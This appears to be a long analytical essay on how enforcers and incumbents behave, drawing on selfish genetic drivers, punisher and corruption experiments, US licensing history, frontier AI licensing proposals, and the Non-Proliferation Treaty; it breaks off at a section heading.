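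A harmful cheat can therefore persist in a group for a very long time without any enforcer stopping it, even when thousands of genes would gain from doing so. Even without enforcement, the cheat may not take over, because its own harmful effects and females' mating habits can limit its spread.

The *wtf* genes have probably been able to drive for even longer, more than 100 million years, although their suppressors arise easily. Xu and colleagues found that defunct *wtf* genes had revived when cells copied sequence into them from working relatives. In *Recombination shapes the diversification of the wtf meiotic drivers*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) joined parts of two *wtf* genes and tested the result in baker's yeast. The new gene made a poison that its own antidote could neutralise but neither parent gene's antidote could. The new gene did not drive in a fission yeast mating, so it remains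 uncertain whether new drivers arise this way in nature.

### Exact measurements from a few genes

Zanette and colleagues could not tell how many extra sons a bumblebee worker gained by eating eggs. In yeast, researchers could remove a single gene and record which spores survived. They needed only 406 spores to tell whether a suppressor protects all spores or only those that carry it, which they could not have learned by watching an insect attack its rival.

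Researchers have achieved this precision in very few systems. In 2018, *wtf18-2* was only the fourth drive suppressor gene that anyone had isolated. In *Disruption of small RNAs and mechanistic variation in Segregation Distorter*, Edvalson, Wei and colleagues (2026) note that the genes that modify Segregation Distorter's strength are still unidentified. They also found that making *Responder* more active weakened one version of the driver but not another, so results from one version may not apply even to close relatives.

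The known cases may also be unrepresentative. Presgraves and colleagues point out in their 2026 review that biologists easily overlook drivers that are weak, that every individual already carries, or that a suppressor has silenced. The most successful suppressors are therefore among the hardest to find, and nobody yet knows whether most of them work like *Nmy*, which benefits every sperm, or like *wtf18-2*.

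## Laboratory experiments on people given the power to punish

Economists can create an enforcer in the laboratory by picking a participant at random and giving that person the power to fine the others. Most of these experiments build on the public-goods game, a version of the shared-pasture problem in which people decide how much to contribute to a common pool instead of how much to take from it.

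In a typical version, four players each receive 20 tokens and choose how many to put into a common pot, keeping the rest. The experimenters double the pot and divide it equally, so players get back only half of each token they contribute. Each player ends with 40 tokens if everyone contributes everything, and with 20 if nobody contributes. A free-rider among three full contributors ends with 50, while the others end with 30. Muthukrishna (2018), in *Corruption, Cooperation, and the Evolution of Prosocial Institutions*, reports that players in rich Western countries put in about half their money at first, and that contributions then dwindle to zero.

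A designated punisher can contribute to the pot and shares in it like everyone else, but can also take tokens from the other three players. A fine of 10 tokens cancels the gain from contributing nothing. A punisher who cares only about money should therefore contribute nothing and make the others contribute everything, which gives the punisher 50 tokens and the others 30 each. The group earns 140 tokens, compared with 160 if the punisher also contributed and 80 if nobody did. The punisher is exploiting the other players, but they still earn more than they would without enforcement.

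### Punishers who exempt themselves

*Selfish punishers* (Hoeft and Mill, 2017) found that punishers made the others contribute while giving significantly less themselves, and that this became more pronounced over time. *Abuse of power* (Hoeft and Mill, 2024) varied how much power the punisher had and how much the other players could see. It reused some of the earlier data, so the two papers are not independent evidence.

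The 2024 experiment involved 384 people, many of them students, in 96 groups of four at a laboratory in Bonn. Each punisher kept the role for all 30 rounds. Punishers paid nothing to fine people, and any fining points they didn't use were worthless. Some punishers had 30 of these points a round, enough to deter three free-riders, while others had 120, enough to wipe out everyone else's earnings. Players in half the groups saw what each member had contributed, while the rest saw only the total.

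Hoeft and Mill defined abuse as a punisher fining someone who had contributed more than the punisher had. They measured its size as the difference between the highest contribution the punisher fined and the punisher's own contribution. A punisher who gave 5 tokens and fined someone for giving 18 had a difference of 13.

| Points for fines | What the other players saw | Punishers who abused their power at least once | Average gap (tokens) |
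|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Total only | 88% | 7.2 |
| 30 | Each contribution | 83% | 5.8 |
| 120 | Total only | 83% | 8.5 |
| 120 | Each contribution | 79% | 4.0 |

Punishers contributed 9.4 tokens a round on average, and the other players 16.2. At those averages, a punisher earned about 40 tokens a round and each other player about 33 before fines. The other players gave more after being fined, and the punisher's own contributions hardly affected how much they gave. But they could not leave the group or agree among themselves to resist.

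When punishers had 120 points, making their contributions visible halved the gap, a difference of 0.8 standard deviations. With 30 points, the difference was 0.2 standard deviations and could easily be due to chance. Extra power had no clear effect on how often punishers abused it. But when contributions were hidden, the gap grew by about 0.17 tokens a round with 120 points and 0.07 with 30. With 120 points and visible contributions, it hardly grew.

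Hoeft and Mill had expected the opposite, that greater power would make punishers less sensitive to being seen. They suggest that very powerful people may see their position as a responsibility, while those with less power worry about losing it. They proposed this explanation after seeing the results, and each condition had only 24 groups, so the pattern needs to be replicated before anyone uses it to design an institution.

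The averages also obscure the fact that some punishers behaved well. Most punishers tended to contribute either everything or nothing. Among those with 120 points, half contributed everything when the others could see their contributions, compared with 22 per cent when the others could not.

Some of what Hoeft and Mill call abuse might be innocent. A punisher trying to raise everyone's contributions step by step could match last round's level and still fine people for not going higher. To check this, Hoeft and Mill compared the standard each punisher enforced with that punisher's contribution in the next round, and the results did not change. A punisher might also feel entitled to give less in return for the work of monitoring. But in a later study, *Normative Acceptance of Power Abuse*, Hoeft, Mill and Vostroknutov (2025) found general agreement that it is inappropriate for people in power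 to give too little while making others give more.

But people randomly exposed to such treatment judged it less inappropriate than people who were spared it. The study had over 280 participants, according to the university's announcement (University of Mannheim, 2025), in which Mill explains the result by saying that victims adapt to their circumstances without being persuaded. If he is right, habit may be another reason why few people challenge an established regulator.

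### Leaders who can take more

An enforcer may also have direct control over other people's money. *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues, 2015) let leaders decide how much everyone earned, without involving punishment. The first study recruited 478 students at a Swiss business school and made 162 of them leaders. A leader with one follower could accept a default split of 220 points for the leader and 190 for the follower, give up 10 points to raise the follower's share by 20, or gain 50 points by reducing the follower's share by 60.

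Some leaders had more power because they had three followers, a fourth option, or both. The fourth option gave the leader 150 extra points and took 180 from the followers. The table shows the estimated chance that a leader chose a harmful option.

| | Three options | Four options |
|---|---|---|
| One follower | 39% | 59% |
| Three followers | 61% | 78% |

These effects are large, but they don't show that power changed the leaders' character, because leaders may have responded to a bigger temptation or to less harm per victim. The fourth option tripled the reward for doing harm, and a leader with three followers could gain 50 points by taking 20 from each instead of 60 from one. Either response would still matter for the kind of licensing rule that Stigler described, which costs each customer very little.

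The second study, with 168 leaders, tested whether a clear standard of conduct would restrain them. The researchers first asked participants what a responsible leader should do, and told everyone that only 3 per cent had chosen the harmful option. They then gave 72 randomly chosen leaders two more followers and, later, the very harmful fourth option. Corruption was highest among leaders with both high power and high natural testosterone. Scores on an honesty questionnaire predicted how leaders behaved at the start, but honesty did not protect them from the effect of power. Choosing honest officials may therefore be a weak safeguard if their powers later grow.

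### Bribing the punisher

In *Corrupting cooperation and how anti-corruption strategies may backfire*, Muthukrishna, Francois and colleagues (2017) tested another way for a punisher to profit, by taking bribes. They had 274 people in Canada, with an average age of 21, play in groups of four to seven. Each player had 10 points to keep or contribute. Every round, the experimenters drew a new leader, who could use tax money to fine the others. In the bribery version, players could also offer points to the leader, who then chose whether to accept each player's offer, fine that player or do nothing.

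Every point in the pot paid each player, including the leader, either 0.3 or 0.6 points, depending on the condition. A leader therefore gained more from a bribe than from a contribution of the same size, although the group gained more from the contribution. When bribery was possible, average contributions fell by 25 per cent, or 1.4 points out of 10. Some leaders could remove three points from a player for every tax point they spent, while others could remove only one. The odds of accepting a bribe were about twice as high for the stronger leaders, with a plausible range from 1.2 to 3.4 times. When the pot paid the lower rate, stronger leaders raised contributions if bribery was impossible but lowered them if it was possible.

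Muthukrishna and colleagues also tested two kinds of transparency. Under partial transparency, players saw what the leader had contributed to the pot. Under full transparency, they also saw everyone's contributions and bribes, without names, and how the leader had responded to each. The table expresses the changes in standard deviations, and one standard deviation is about 3 points.

| Return from the pot | Leader's power | Effect of allowing bribery | Effect of adding partial transparency | Effect of adding full transparency |
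|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Weak | −0.21 | −0.10 | about 0 |
| Low | Strong | −0.53 | about 0 | +0.47 |
| High | Weak | −0.39 | +0.09 | +0.24 |
| High | Strong | −0.57 | +0.13 | +0.32 |

When returns were low, full transparency recovered most of the loss from bribery under strong leaders, but partial transparency backfired under weak ones. Muthukrishna attributes this to what people learn from seeing others' behaviour. If the leader contributes little and cannot punish effectively, players learn that contributing is unlikely to benefit them. If they can also see bribes, they may learn how large a bribe to offer rather than whether to offer one.

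The explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not rule out others. The backfire was also small, about a third of a point out of 10, and appeared in only one of the eight comparisons. The better-supported conclusion is that transparency has less effect when the enforcer is weak. The Bonn experiment had a similar result, but its weaker punishers could still deter everyone, so the two results may have different causes.

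A third remedy forced leaders to put all their own points into the pot. The researchers modelled it on Singapore, which links ministers' pay to the country's economic output. It, too, helped when leaders were strong or returns were high, and failed or backfired when leaders were weak and returns were low. But it was a poor test of performance pay, because the leader's own points went into the pot whatever the leader did, and each point another player contributed still earned the leader only 0.3 or 0.6 points, less than a one-point bribe. To align the leader's interest with the group's, a contribution from another player would have had to earn the leader at least as much as a bribe.

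### Rotation, outsiders and elections

Designated punishers have often behaved well when the rules gave them less room to exploit the role. A single punisher sustained cooperation in an experiment by O'Gorman, Henrich and van Vugt, *Constraining free-riding in public goods games*, which Hoeft and Mill later discussed in *Abuse of power*. The punisher changed at random every round, so nobody could demand high contributions over many rounds while giving little. In another experiment that Hoeft and Mill discuss, the punisher was an outsider who received nothing from the pot. Punishers in both experiments were willing to enforce contributions at their own expense.

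Leaders also changed every round in Canada, but this did not prevent bribery. A punisher who wants to live off other people's contributions needs time to train them to contribute, but a bribe pays at once. Short terms might therefore stop officials from building up a privileged position but not from selling favours.

Central punishers may also be more careful about whom they punish. *Monopolizing Sanctioning Power under Noise Eliminates Perverse Punishment But Does Not Increase Cooperation* (Fischer, Grechenig and Meier, 2016) compared a central punisher with players who could all punish one another. Only the peer punishers often punished people who had cooperated. When players had somewhat unreliable information about one another's contributions, peer punishment escalated and wasted much of the group's earnings, although it kept cooperation going for longer.

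Elections are a less certain remedy. Hoeft and Mill cite experiments by Castillo and colleagues in which players elected their punisher, and the elected punishers still contributed too little. Elections may still help, since elected punishers may behave better than randomly chosen ones.

Visibility can also fail to restrain officials when nobody can act on what they see. In an experiment by Khadjavi and colleagues, which Hoeft and Mill also describe, officials stole more when everyone could see what all the groups were doing. But the officials also learned more about the other players, and may have stolen to punish those who gave little.

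In the Bonn, Swiss and Canadian experiments, the other players had no way to punish the person in charge directly. Hoeft and Mill cite earlier bribery experiments in which corruption fell when it was harder to hide and carried a risk of punishment. This supports giving someone the power to punish the punisher, which some papers on formal models of corruption also recommend. Hoeft and Mill also cite experiments in which people who could punish one another fell into cycles of revenge, so a court or another independent body might use that power better than people the punisher has just fined.

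### Small payments and fixed terms

The participants had little money at stake. In Bonn, they earned an average of €14.54 for an hour and a half, including €4 for turning up. Each token was worth 30 cents, but each round had only a one-in-sixty chance of counting towards a player's pay. Contributing nothing for one round was therefore worth about 5 cents on average. Higher stakes might have made some punishers behave better, because more of other people's money would have been at risk, and others worse, because the reward would have been harder to resist.

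Selecting punishers at random lets researchers separate the effects of power from the kind of person who seeks it, but regulators apply for their jobs and employers screen them. Regulators also have a mandate, whereas Hoeft and Mill deliberately gave punishers no instructions about what to enforce. A written duty might restrain officials or give them a respectable reason to demand more from others.

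None of these punishers worked in an organisation. They had no superiors, colleagues, budget or professional reputation, and they could not change the rules or extend their terms. Over many years, an agency can do some of these things or lobby for them. In Bonn, even the most selfish punisher lost all power after the thirtieth round, so the experiment could not test whether people would punish others to stay in office.

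## Historical and statistical studies of licensing and incumbents

Licensing authorities leave decades of records showing who asked for a restriction and who failed to meet it. Where some states required a licence and others didn't, economists can also compare pay, prices and deaths between them.

### Radio and television

In the early 1920s Herbert Hoover, then US Secretary of Commerce, assigned frequencies to radio stations. A federal court ruled in 1926 that he could not penalise a station for leaving its frequency. About 200 new stations went on the air within months, often drowning out existing ones. Established broadcasters had wanted firmer federal control for years, and many listeners now wanted it too. The Radio Act of 1927 created a five-member Federal Radio Commission to grant licences according to the "public interest, convenience, or necessity".

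The Federal Radio Commission let most existing stations continue under the Radio Act of 1927 and gave the best channels to large commercial ones with good equipment. It did so even though the Act ended all existing licences after 60 days, limited new ones to three years and made owners give up any claim to a frequency. The commission also declined to widen the broadcast band to make room for more stations, a change that leading broadcasters opposed. In 1928 it told 164 stations, most of them small, to prove that they served the public. Robert McChesney reported in *Telecommunications, Mass Media, and Democracy* (1993) that colleges and universities had 95 stations in 1927 and fewer than half as many by 1930.

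Thomas Hazlett (1990), in *The Rationality of U.S. Regulation of the Broadcast Spectrum*, argued that interference between stations did not require licensing. An Illinois court had already begun protecting whichever station used a frequency first, much as courts protect property. On his account, licensing suited the big broadcasters, who gained protection from newcomers, and politicians, who gained influence over broadcasters. He may be right about the motives, but nobody can know how well the courts would have handled hundreds of such disputes.

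The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) took over radio licensing in 1934. In September 1948 it stopped processing applications for new television stations because it had put stations on the same channel too close together and their signals were interfering. The FCC intended the freeze to last several months, but it continued until April 1952. Stations that already had permits could still open, so 108 were on the air when the freeze ended, but many cities had only one or two and Denver had none.

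Four networks competed for these stations. NBC and CBS, which already had strong radio networks, signed up most of them, while ABC and DuMont struggled to reach enough viewers. The FCC's 1952 plan then spread channels over nearly 1,300 communities, leaving few cities with four good channels. Many of the new channels were in the UHF band, which most television sets could not receive. DuMont closed in 1956, and no lasting fourth commercial network appeared until Fox in 1986.

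Noll, Peck and McGowan (1973), in *Economic Aspects of Television Regulation*, argued that powerful regional stations would have allowed more networks to survive. The freeze does not fully explain DuMont's failure, because its other problems included having no radio network and having a part-owner, Paramount, whose stations counted towards DuMont's legal limit. But although the FCC had a sound technical reason for the freeze, it gave the two leading networks more than three years in which their rivals could hardly grow.

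The FCC's later curbs on cable were more deliberate. Cable companies started by serving places with poor reception, but by the 1960s they were importing signals from distant cities, and local broadcasters asked for protection. From 1966, a cable company in one of the 100 largest markets had to show at a hearing that importing distant signals would serve the public interest. The FCC especially wanted to protect the UHF stations that its plan had put at a disadvantage. It also limited the films and sport that pay channels could show, until a federal appeals court struck down those limits in 1977. In 1979 an FCC inquiry found that cable did broadcasters little harm, and in 1980 the commission repealed its main restrictions on distant signals.

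Broadcast licences still exist, but in 1996 Congress abolished the hearings in which a challenger could compete for an expiring licence. By then, cable and satellite had given viewers many other channels.

### The telephone monopoly

AT&T's main telephone patents expired in the 1890s, and by 1907 independent companies had about half of the telephones in the United States. AT&T's president, Theodore Vail, bought rivals and welcomed government regulation, which he thought would suit a single national system better than competition would. State commissions, joined by the FCC in 1934, set AT&T's rates and controlled whether other companies could enter the market. The arrangement also suited the regulators, who could use profits from long-distance calls to keep household bills low.

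AT&T policed what customers attached to the network. Its tariff, the terms of service it filed with regulators, banned equipment it had not supplied, and its subsidiary made most of what it did supply. One banned product was the Hush-A-Phone, a cup that fitted over the mouthpiece to keep people nearby from overhearing a call. The FCC sided with AT&T in 1955. A year later an appeals court overruled the FCC, holding that customers could use their telephones in ways that were "privately beneficial without being publicly detrimental".

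In 1968 the FCC applied that principle to the Carterfone, which connected two-way radios to the telephone network, and struck down the general ban. AT&T then made customers who connected their own equipment rent a protective device from it. AT&T had a real safety argument, because faulty equipment could injure repair workers or disrupt other people's calls. But a technical standard that any manufacturer could meet would also prevent these harms, and in the later 1970s the FCC replaced AT&T's device with a public registration scheme.

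MCI, a new company, applied in 1963 to offer businesses private microwave links between Chicago and St Louis. AT&T objected that MCI would take the profitable routes and leave it to serve everyone else. The FCC took six years to approve the application, by four votes to three. When MCI began selling ordinary long-distance calls in 1975, the FCC ordered it to stop, but an appeals court overruled the commission. Meanwhile, the Justice Department had sued AT&T under antitrust law. AT&T agreed in 1982 to give up its local telephone companies, and the break-up took effect in 1984.

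The FCC helped to open the market in 1968 and 1969 but tried to keep parts of it closed in 1955 and 1975. Outsiders with the power to overrule the agency were much of the reason the market opened, and cheap microwave links gave a newcomer something to sell.

### The airline regulator that closed

The airlines asked for federal control of routes and fares, and Congress provided it in 1938. The agency that became the Civil Aeronautics Board gave permanent certificates to 16 airlines that were already flying. A Senate subcommittee later counted 79 applications between 1950 and 1974 from companies seeking to become major scheduled airlines. The board granted none, although it admitted small airlines on local routes.

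The CAB did not regulate airlines that flew within a single state, so economists could compare their fares with regulated ones. In *Airline Regulation in America*, William Jordan (1970) estimated that fares within California were roughly a third to a half lower than they would have been under the CAB. Regulation may not explain the whole difference, because California's mild weather and busy routes made flying there unusually cheap. But Southwest Airlines later offered similarly low fares within Texas.

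In a 1975 report, CAB staff recommended ending most of this system, which an agency devoted to its own survival would be expected to defend. President Carter appointed the economist Alfred Kahn as chairman in 1977, and Kahn let airlines cut fares and enter new routes while urging Congress to remove the board's powers. Most of the large airlines initially opposed the change. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 set dates for phasing out the controls, and the board closed at the end of 1984.

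The CAB is a serious counterexample to the claim that regulators always entrench themselves, but its circumstances were unusual. Kahn came from outside the agency, and his reputation rested on his economics rather than on the agency's size. Senate hearings had publicised the board's record, and Presidents Ford and Carter both supported reform. In *The Politics of Deregulation* (1985), Martha Derthick and Paul Quirk stressed the influence of such leaders and of economists' ideas.

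It also helped that the CAB was not responsible for safety. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licensed aircraft, pilots and airlines for safety, so Congress could abolish the economic licence, which had limited competition, and leave the safety licences in place. Nancy Rose (1992), in *Fear of Flying?*, found no evidence that deregulation had made flying more dangerous.

### Pay, employment and quality in licensed occupations

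About one in five employed working-age Americans holds an occupational licence, which usually requires completing training and passing an exam. In *Analyzing the Extent and Influence of Occupational Licensing on the Labor Market* (2013), Morris Kleiner and Alan Krueger surveyed about 2,500 workers and found that those with licences earned about 18 per cent more than comparable workers without them. In *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (2020), Anderson, Brown and colleagues put the wage premium at 11 to 18 per cent across Kleiner and Krueger's studies.

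This design has trouble separating the effect of a licence from the kind of person who gets one. Kleiner and Soltas (2022), in *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States*, therefore compared whole occupations across states, using survey data from 2015 onwards. For example, Minnesota licenses dental assistants but Wisconsin doesn't, and Arizona licenses electricians but New Mexico doesn't. They tested whether an occupation differs where more of its workers have licences, after adjusting for what is typical of that state and of that occupation nationwide. This method works only if the remaining differences in licensing are effectively arbitrary. If states tend to license occupations that are already shrinking or well organised, the estimates will be wrong.

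Kleiner and Soltas found that licensing an occupation raised hourly pay by 15 per cent and hours per worker by 3 per cent, but reduced employment by 29 per cent. Together these figures imply that customers spent roughly 16 per cent less on the occupation's services.

Higher pay doesn't show whether a licence protects customers or practitioners, because better-trained workers would also earn more. Kleiner and Soltas distinguish the two by estimating how much more customers are willing to pay for licensed work. If customers value the training enough, demand rises and employment need not fall. They estimate that the extra value offsets 80 per cent of the price increase. If the price of a $100 service rises to $115, for example, customers value it about $12 more and are $3 worse off. Overall, licensing destroys about 12 per cent of the value that workers and customers gain from the occupation,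 and workers bear 70 per cent of that loss.

Newcomers lose from licensing because higher pay compensates them for only 60 per cent of the cost of the required training. New laws often "grandfather" existing practitioners, which means exempting them from the new requirements. These practitioners get the extra pay without the training, which may explain why practitioners often campaign for licensing. Kleiner and Soltas note that their results are consistent with support for licensing among people already in the occupation.

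The results apply only to occupations that some states license and others don't, which excludes universally licensed ones such as medicine and law. Kleiner and Soltas find that customers value licensing more in occupations where it is more common, and extrapolating from this, they estimate that it does more good than harm in the universally licensed ones. They assume that customers judge quality correctly and that bad work harms nobody else, and acknowledge that this leaves out some of the best reasons for licensing, such as protecting passers-by from unsafe construction.

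Other studies measure quality directly. As Anderson and colleagues recount, Kleiner and Kudrle found that Air Force recruits' teeth were no healthier in states with the strictest licensing of dentists, although basic dental work cost more there. Other researchers found that stopping nurse practitioners from prescribing controlled drugs raised the price of children's check-ups without affecting infant deaths. But Hotz and Xiao found that child-care regulation led to fewer centres and better care. Most of these studies compare stricter rules with looser ones, so they can't show what would happen with no licensing at all.

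### Dentists who policed their competitors

In North Carolina a licensing board acted directly against its members' competitors. Six of the eight members of the State Board of Dental Examiners had to be practising dentists, and other dentists elected them. Dentists there had been whitening teeth since the 1990s, and by 2003 people without dental training were offering the service for less in shopping malls and salons. Dentists complained to the board, mostly about the low prices, and few mentioned harm to customers.

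According to the Supreme Court's 2015 opinion, reproduced by FindLaw, a dentist led the board's investigation, and neither the hygienist nor the consumer representative on the board took part. From 2006 the board sent at least 47 letters ordering people to stop, many of which warned that practising dentistry without a licence was a crime. Oyez, an archive of Supreme Court cases, counts 29 whitening providers among the recipients. State law did not specify that whitening was dentistry. The board could have made a formal rule or gone to court, but either step would have exposed its view to independent review. It also told mall operators that whitening kiosks were illegal and suggested that they expel them. The providers stopped, and makers of over-the-counter whitening products left the state.

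The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ruled that the board had restrained trade illegally. It rejected the board's safety argument, citing extensive evidence that teeth whitening by nondentists was safe. The board replied that, as a state agency, it was immune from antitrust law. The Supreme Court disagreed by six votes to three, holding that a board controlled by people active in the market has immunity only if the state actively supervises it. The supervisor cannot be active in the market itself. It must have the power to veto or change the board's decisions, and it must actually review their substance rather than merely have the authority to do so.

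The majority reasoned that professional standards and private interests can blend in ways that even the people involved find hard to notice, and it did not accuse the dentists of bad faith. Their conduct resembled selfish policing in bumblebees, since the enforcers gained customers by removing rivals. Justice Samuel Alito warned in dissent of far-reaching effects, as the Associated Press reported, and the board's chief operations officer told Legal News (2015) that the ruling could "massively disrupt professional regulation". Many boards rely on practitioners because they understand the work, and an outside supervisor may lack the knowledge to overrule them sensibly.

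This case shows in unusual detail how a licensing board can extend its authority to a service that the legislature never mentioned, but one case isn't enough to establish how often boards do this.

### Midwives and maternal deaths

Doctors also had a financial interest in licensing midwives, who competed with them for births. In the early twentieth century, doctors and health officials blamed midwives for childbed fever, an infection that caused about half of all maternal deaths. Some wanted to abolish midwifery, while others proposed licensing and training midwives. Studies at the time found that mothers attended by doctors died at higher rates than those attended by trained midwives, partly because doctors carried infections from other patients. But many midwives were Black or foreign-born and had little political influence to resist the doctors' campaign.

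Between 1900 and 1940, 22 states required midwives to have a licence. Anderson and colleagues compared maternal deaths before and after 18 of these laws with deaths in states that had not yet passed one. They allowed for permanent differences between states, national changes from year to year, and each state's own long-term trend. Licensing reduced maternal deaths by 7 to 8 per cent. Midwives attended about 40 per cent of births before the First World War, so if all the benefit went to their patients, those women's death rate fell by about 18 per cent.

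States that began licensing midwives might also have been improving public health in other ways. Anderson and colleagues tested for this by looking at deaths that midwives could not have prevented. If better general hygiene explained the result, deaths from tetanus and from sepsis unrelated to childbirth should also have fallen, but they did not. Nor did maternal deaths start to fall before the laws took effect. Using separate data from 539 towns and cities, they found a similar estimate of 6.7 per cent after removing each place's own trend.

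Some of the laws openly protected doctors. Several states barred midwives from using forceps or giving drugs, and others made them call a doctor to difficult births. Midwives' share of births fell to 9 per cent by 1940, though women's growing preference for hospitals would have reduced it anyway. Census data show no clear fall in the number of professional midwives after licensing, but they don't measure how many untrained neighbours and relatives stopped attending births.

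The study gives strong evidence that the public benefited from laws that a rival profession had promoted, but it can't separate the effects of the laws' provisions. Training in hygiene may have made midwives safer, or the worst midwives may have stopped practising, and the ban on forceps may have helped or had no effect. In eight of the 18 states, a midwife could get a licence after basic instruction from a nurse or health officer. Even these undemanding laws reduced deaths by about 5 per cent, so the benefit did not depend on making midwives scarce.

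A modern licence can widen the market. Kiser studied births from 1989 to 2021 and found that home births rose by 20 to 30 per cent when states began licensing midwives who were not nurses, with little sign of any effect on the health of mothers or babies. A licence that gives people legal permission to work has a different effect from one imposed on people who could already work legally.

### Which features went with entrenchment

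The table compares the regimes on three features that might help incumbents.

| Regime | Industry members among those deciding | Treatment of existing businesses | Limit on numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio and television | No | Most kept their channels | Yes, through the allocation of channels |
| Telephones | AT&T decided what could connect to its network | AT&T kept its network | Usually one company in each area |
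| Major airlines | No | 16 received permanent certificates | None in law, but the CAB admitted nobody from 1950 to 1974 |
| Teeth whitening in North Carolina | Six of eight board members | Dentists continued and others left | None on the number of dentists |
| Early midwifery | Medical boards in some states | Some states exempted experienced midwives | None |

Limits on entry were most consistently associated with lasting entrenchment. The FCC and the CAB could both turn newcomers away for economic reasons or for lack of room, so incumbents did not need seats on either agency to be protected. In early midwifery licensing, rivals had influence and some incumbents were exempt, but anyone who met a modest standard could qualify. Expiry dates on radio licenses did little to limit entrenchment because renewal was routine. The end date that Congress set for the CAB mattered more because it applied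 to the agency itself.

Five regimes are too few to measure the effect of each feature, and they are famous partly because their outcomes were striking. The features also tend to occur together, and the effect of one can depend on another. Grandfathering, for example, gives existing firms a smaller advantage if newcomers can still get a licence easily.

### Proposals to license frontier AI

The United States does not require a licence to develop a frontier AI model, so only proposals are available for comparison. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Senate committee in May 2023 that a new agency should license AI work above a certain capability level and be able to withdraw the licence. That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed that an independent oversight body issue licences. Developers would have to test their models, manage risks and report incidents, and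 the body's staff would have to follow strong conflict-of-interest rules.

An opinion article published by Common Dreams in October 2026 called for the federal government to require any frontier developer to hold a licence before selling shares to the public. Developers would need independent evaluation before deployment, and insurance and compensation funds in proportion to the harm they might cause. The government could order a pause. The licence would also cover frontier work at already public companies, such as Alphabet and Meta.

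None of these plans fixes the number of licences or reserves seats for developers, so they are much closer to safety licensing by the FAA than to the CAB. But they leave open how long a licence would last and how the law would treat models already in use. Expensive conditions could also limit entry without a formal cap. For example, only the largest companies might be able to afford insurance against a catastrophe, if anyone sold it at all. Requiring such insurance could still be justified, since a small company can also cause great harm, but the effect on newcomers would need watching.

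The risk of industry influence may be greater in the bodies that write the standards. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed making the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government office, the main US overseer of AI. *Of course the government should regulate AI*, an opinion column in the Los Angeles Times, questions whether the office could be independent, because nearly every AI company belongs to a standards consortium run by the office's parent agency. Consortium membership gives companies far less power than the dentists' six votes out of eight, but it could still matter if the office relied on those companies for the tests a developer must pass to release a model.

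*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* argues that a fixed technical threshold that catches only the leading models today will catch smaller companies' models as the technology advances, and that those companies may be unable to comply. It proposes instead that developers could opt in to certification by competing private bodies that the government authorises. Certified developers would gain protection from some lawsuits over misuse by their customers. A newcomer could operate without a certificate, but it would face legal risks that certified rivals avoided.

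If Congress licensed frontier developers, economists would find it hard to judge the results. A national law would leave no unlicensed states for comparison. Kleiner and Soltas's method excludes harm to people outside the transaction, so it would miss the main intended benefit. Anderson and colleagues could detect a 7 per cent change in maternal deaths because such deaths were common, but AI catastrophes might be too rare to study this way. Researchers could more easily measure how many newcomers applied and how long they waited, so they might see the harm to competition long before any gain in safety.

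## The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a case of two-tier control

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) lets five countries keep nuclear weapons and bars every other member from having them. It took effect in 1970 and now has 191 members. People who want international control of AI often cite it as a model, though usually for its inspectors rather than its two tiers.

The United States and the Soviet Union wrote the early drafts of the treaty. In August 1967 they presented one to a disarmament committee in Geneva, and the US government cabled its embassies to seek support for it (National Security Archive, *Aide-Memoire on the Draft Non-Proliferation Treaty*). That draft had no binding promise of disarmament and no expiry date. Other countries insisted on a disarmament article and on a decision after 25 years about whether to continue the treaty, so they had some bargaining power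 before they signed. The UN General Assembly endorsed the treaty in June 1968, with four votes against (Albania, Cuba, Tanzania and Zambia) and 21 abstentions, including France, India and Brazil, according to a record published by the International Atomic Energy Agency.

### What the treaty asks of each tier

Article IX of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China meet this definition. A country cannot enter the upper tier by testing a weapon after that date, so a nuclear-armed country outside the treaty can join only by giving up its weapons.

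Article III requires every member except the five nuclear-weapon states to accept safeguards, which are checks that nobody is diverting nuclear material to weapons. Each government declares its material, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) compare the declaration with what they find. They use seals and cameras to monitor the material between visits. The five nuclear-weapon states have voluntarily let the IAEA into some civilian sites, but inspectors do not check their arsenals.

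Article IV promises every member access to peaceful nuclear technology. Article VI commits every member, not only the five, to negotiate in good faith towards ending the arms race "at an early date" and towards disarmament. It sets no deadline and provides no inspectors. The International Court of Justice advised in 1996 that countries must both hold and conclude such negotiations. In 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested bombs, sued all nine nuclear-armed countries for failing to disarm. Only Britain, India and Pakistan accepted the court's general jurisdiction, and in 2016 the court dismissed those three cases because it found that no legal dispute had existed when the Marshall Islands filed them.

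Article VIII makes the treaty very hard to change. An amendment needs the votes of a majority of members, including all five weapon states and every other member with a seat on the IAEA's 35-member board. Any of the five can therefore block a change, and so can any non-weapon state on the board. Even an approved amendment applies only to countries that ratify it.

### Gain, exemption and removal

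Fewer nuclear-armed countries probably means fewer chances of nuclear war, which benefits the five weapon states along with everyone else. The treaty also helps them keep a military advantage over the countries that have renounced nuclear weapons, and they would value that advantage even if the spread of weapons posed no danger. It is hard to tell from their conduct which benefit matters more to them. In the 1970s the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to abandon weapons programmes, although both governments were friendly and faced adversaries of the United States. American officials may have feared a wider war, or wanted to keep these governments dependent on American protection, or both.

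The five are exempt from the ban on having weapons and from the inspections that enforce it, but they have a leading role in enforcing the ban on others. If the IAEA's board finds that a member has broken its safeguards agreement, it reports the case to the UN Security Council, where the five have permanent seats and vetoes. Their main obligation in return is Article VI, which nobody can enforce against them. The punishers in the Bonn experiment were in a similar position when they fined other players for giving too little while giving less themselves.

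Nobody can remove the five nuclear-weapon states from the upper tier without their agreement. Members could have put pressure on them when the treaty came up for renewal after 25 years, by extending it only for fixed periods and demanding progress on disarmament before each renewal. Instead, on 11 May 1995, they extended it indefinitely in return for a stronger review system and disarmament principles that were not legally binding. A member can still leave by giving three months' notice, with its reasons, to the other members and the Security Council. Leaving frees that country from the rule, but the five keep their weapons, and the country may face sanctions or worse.

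### The record since 1970

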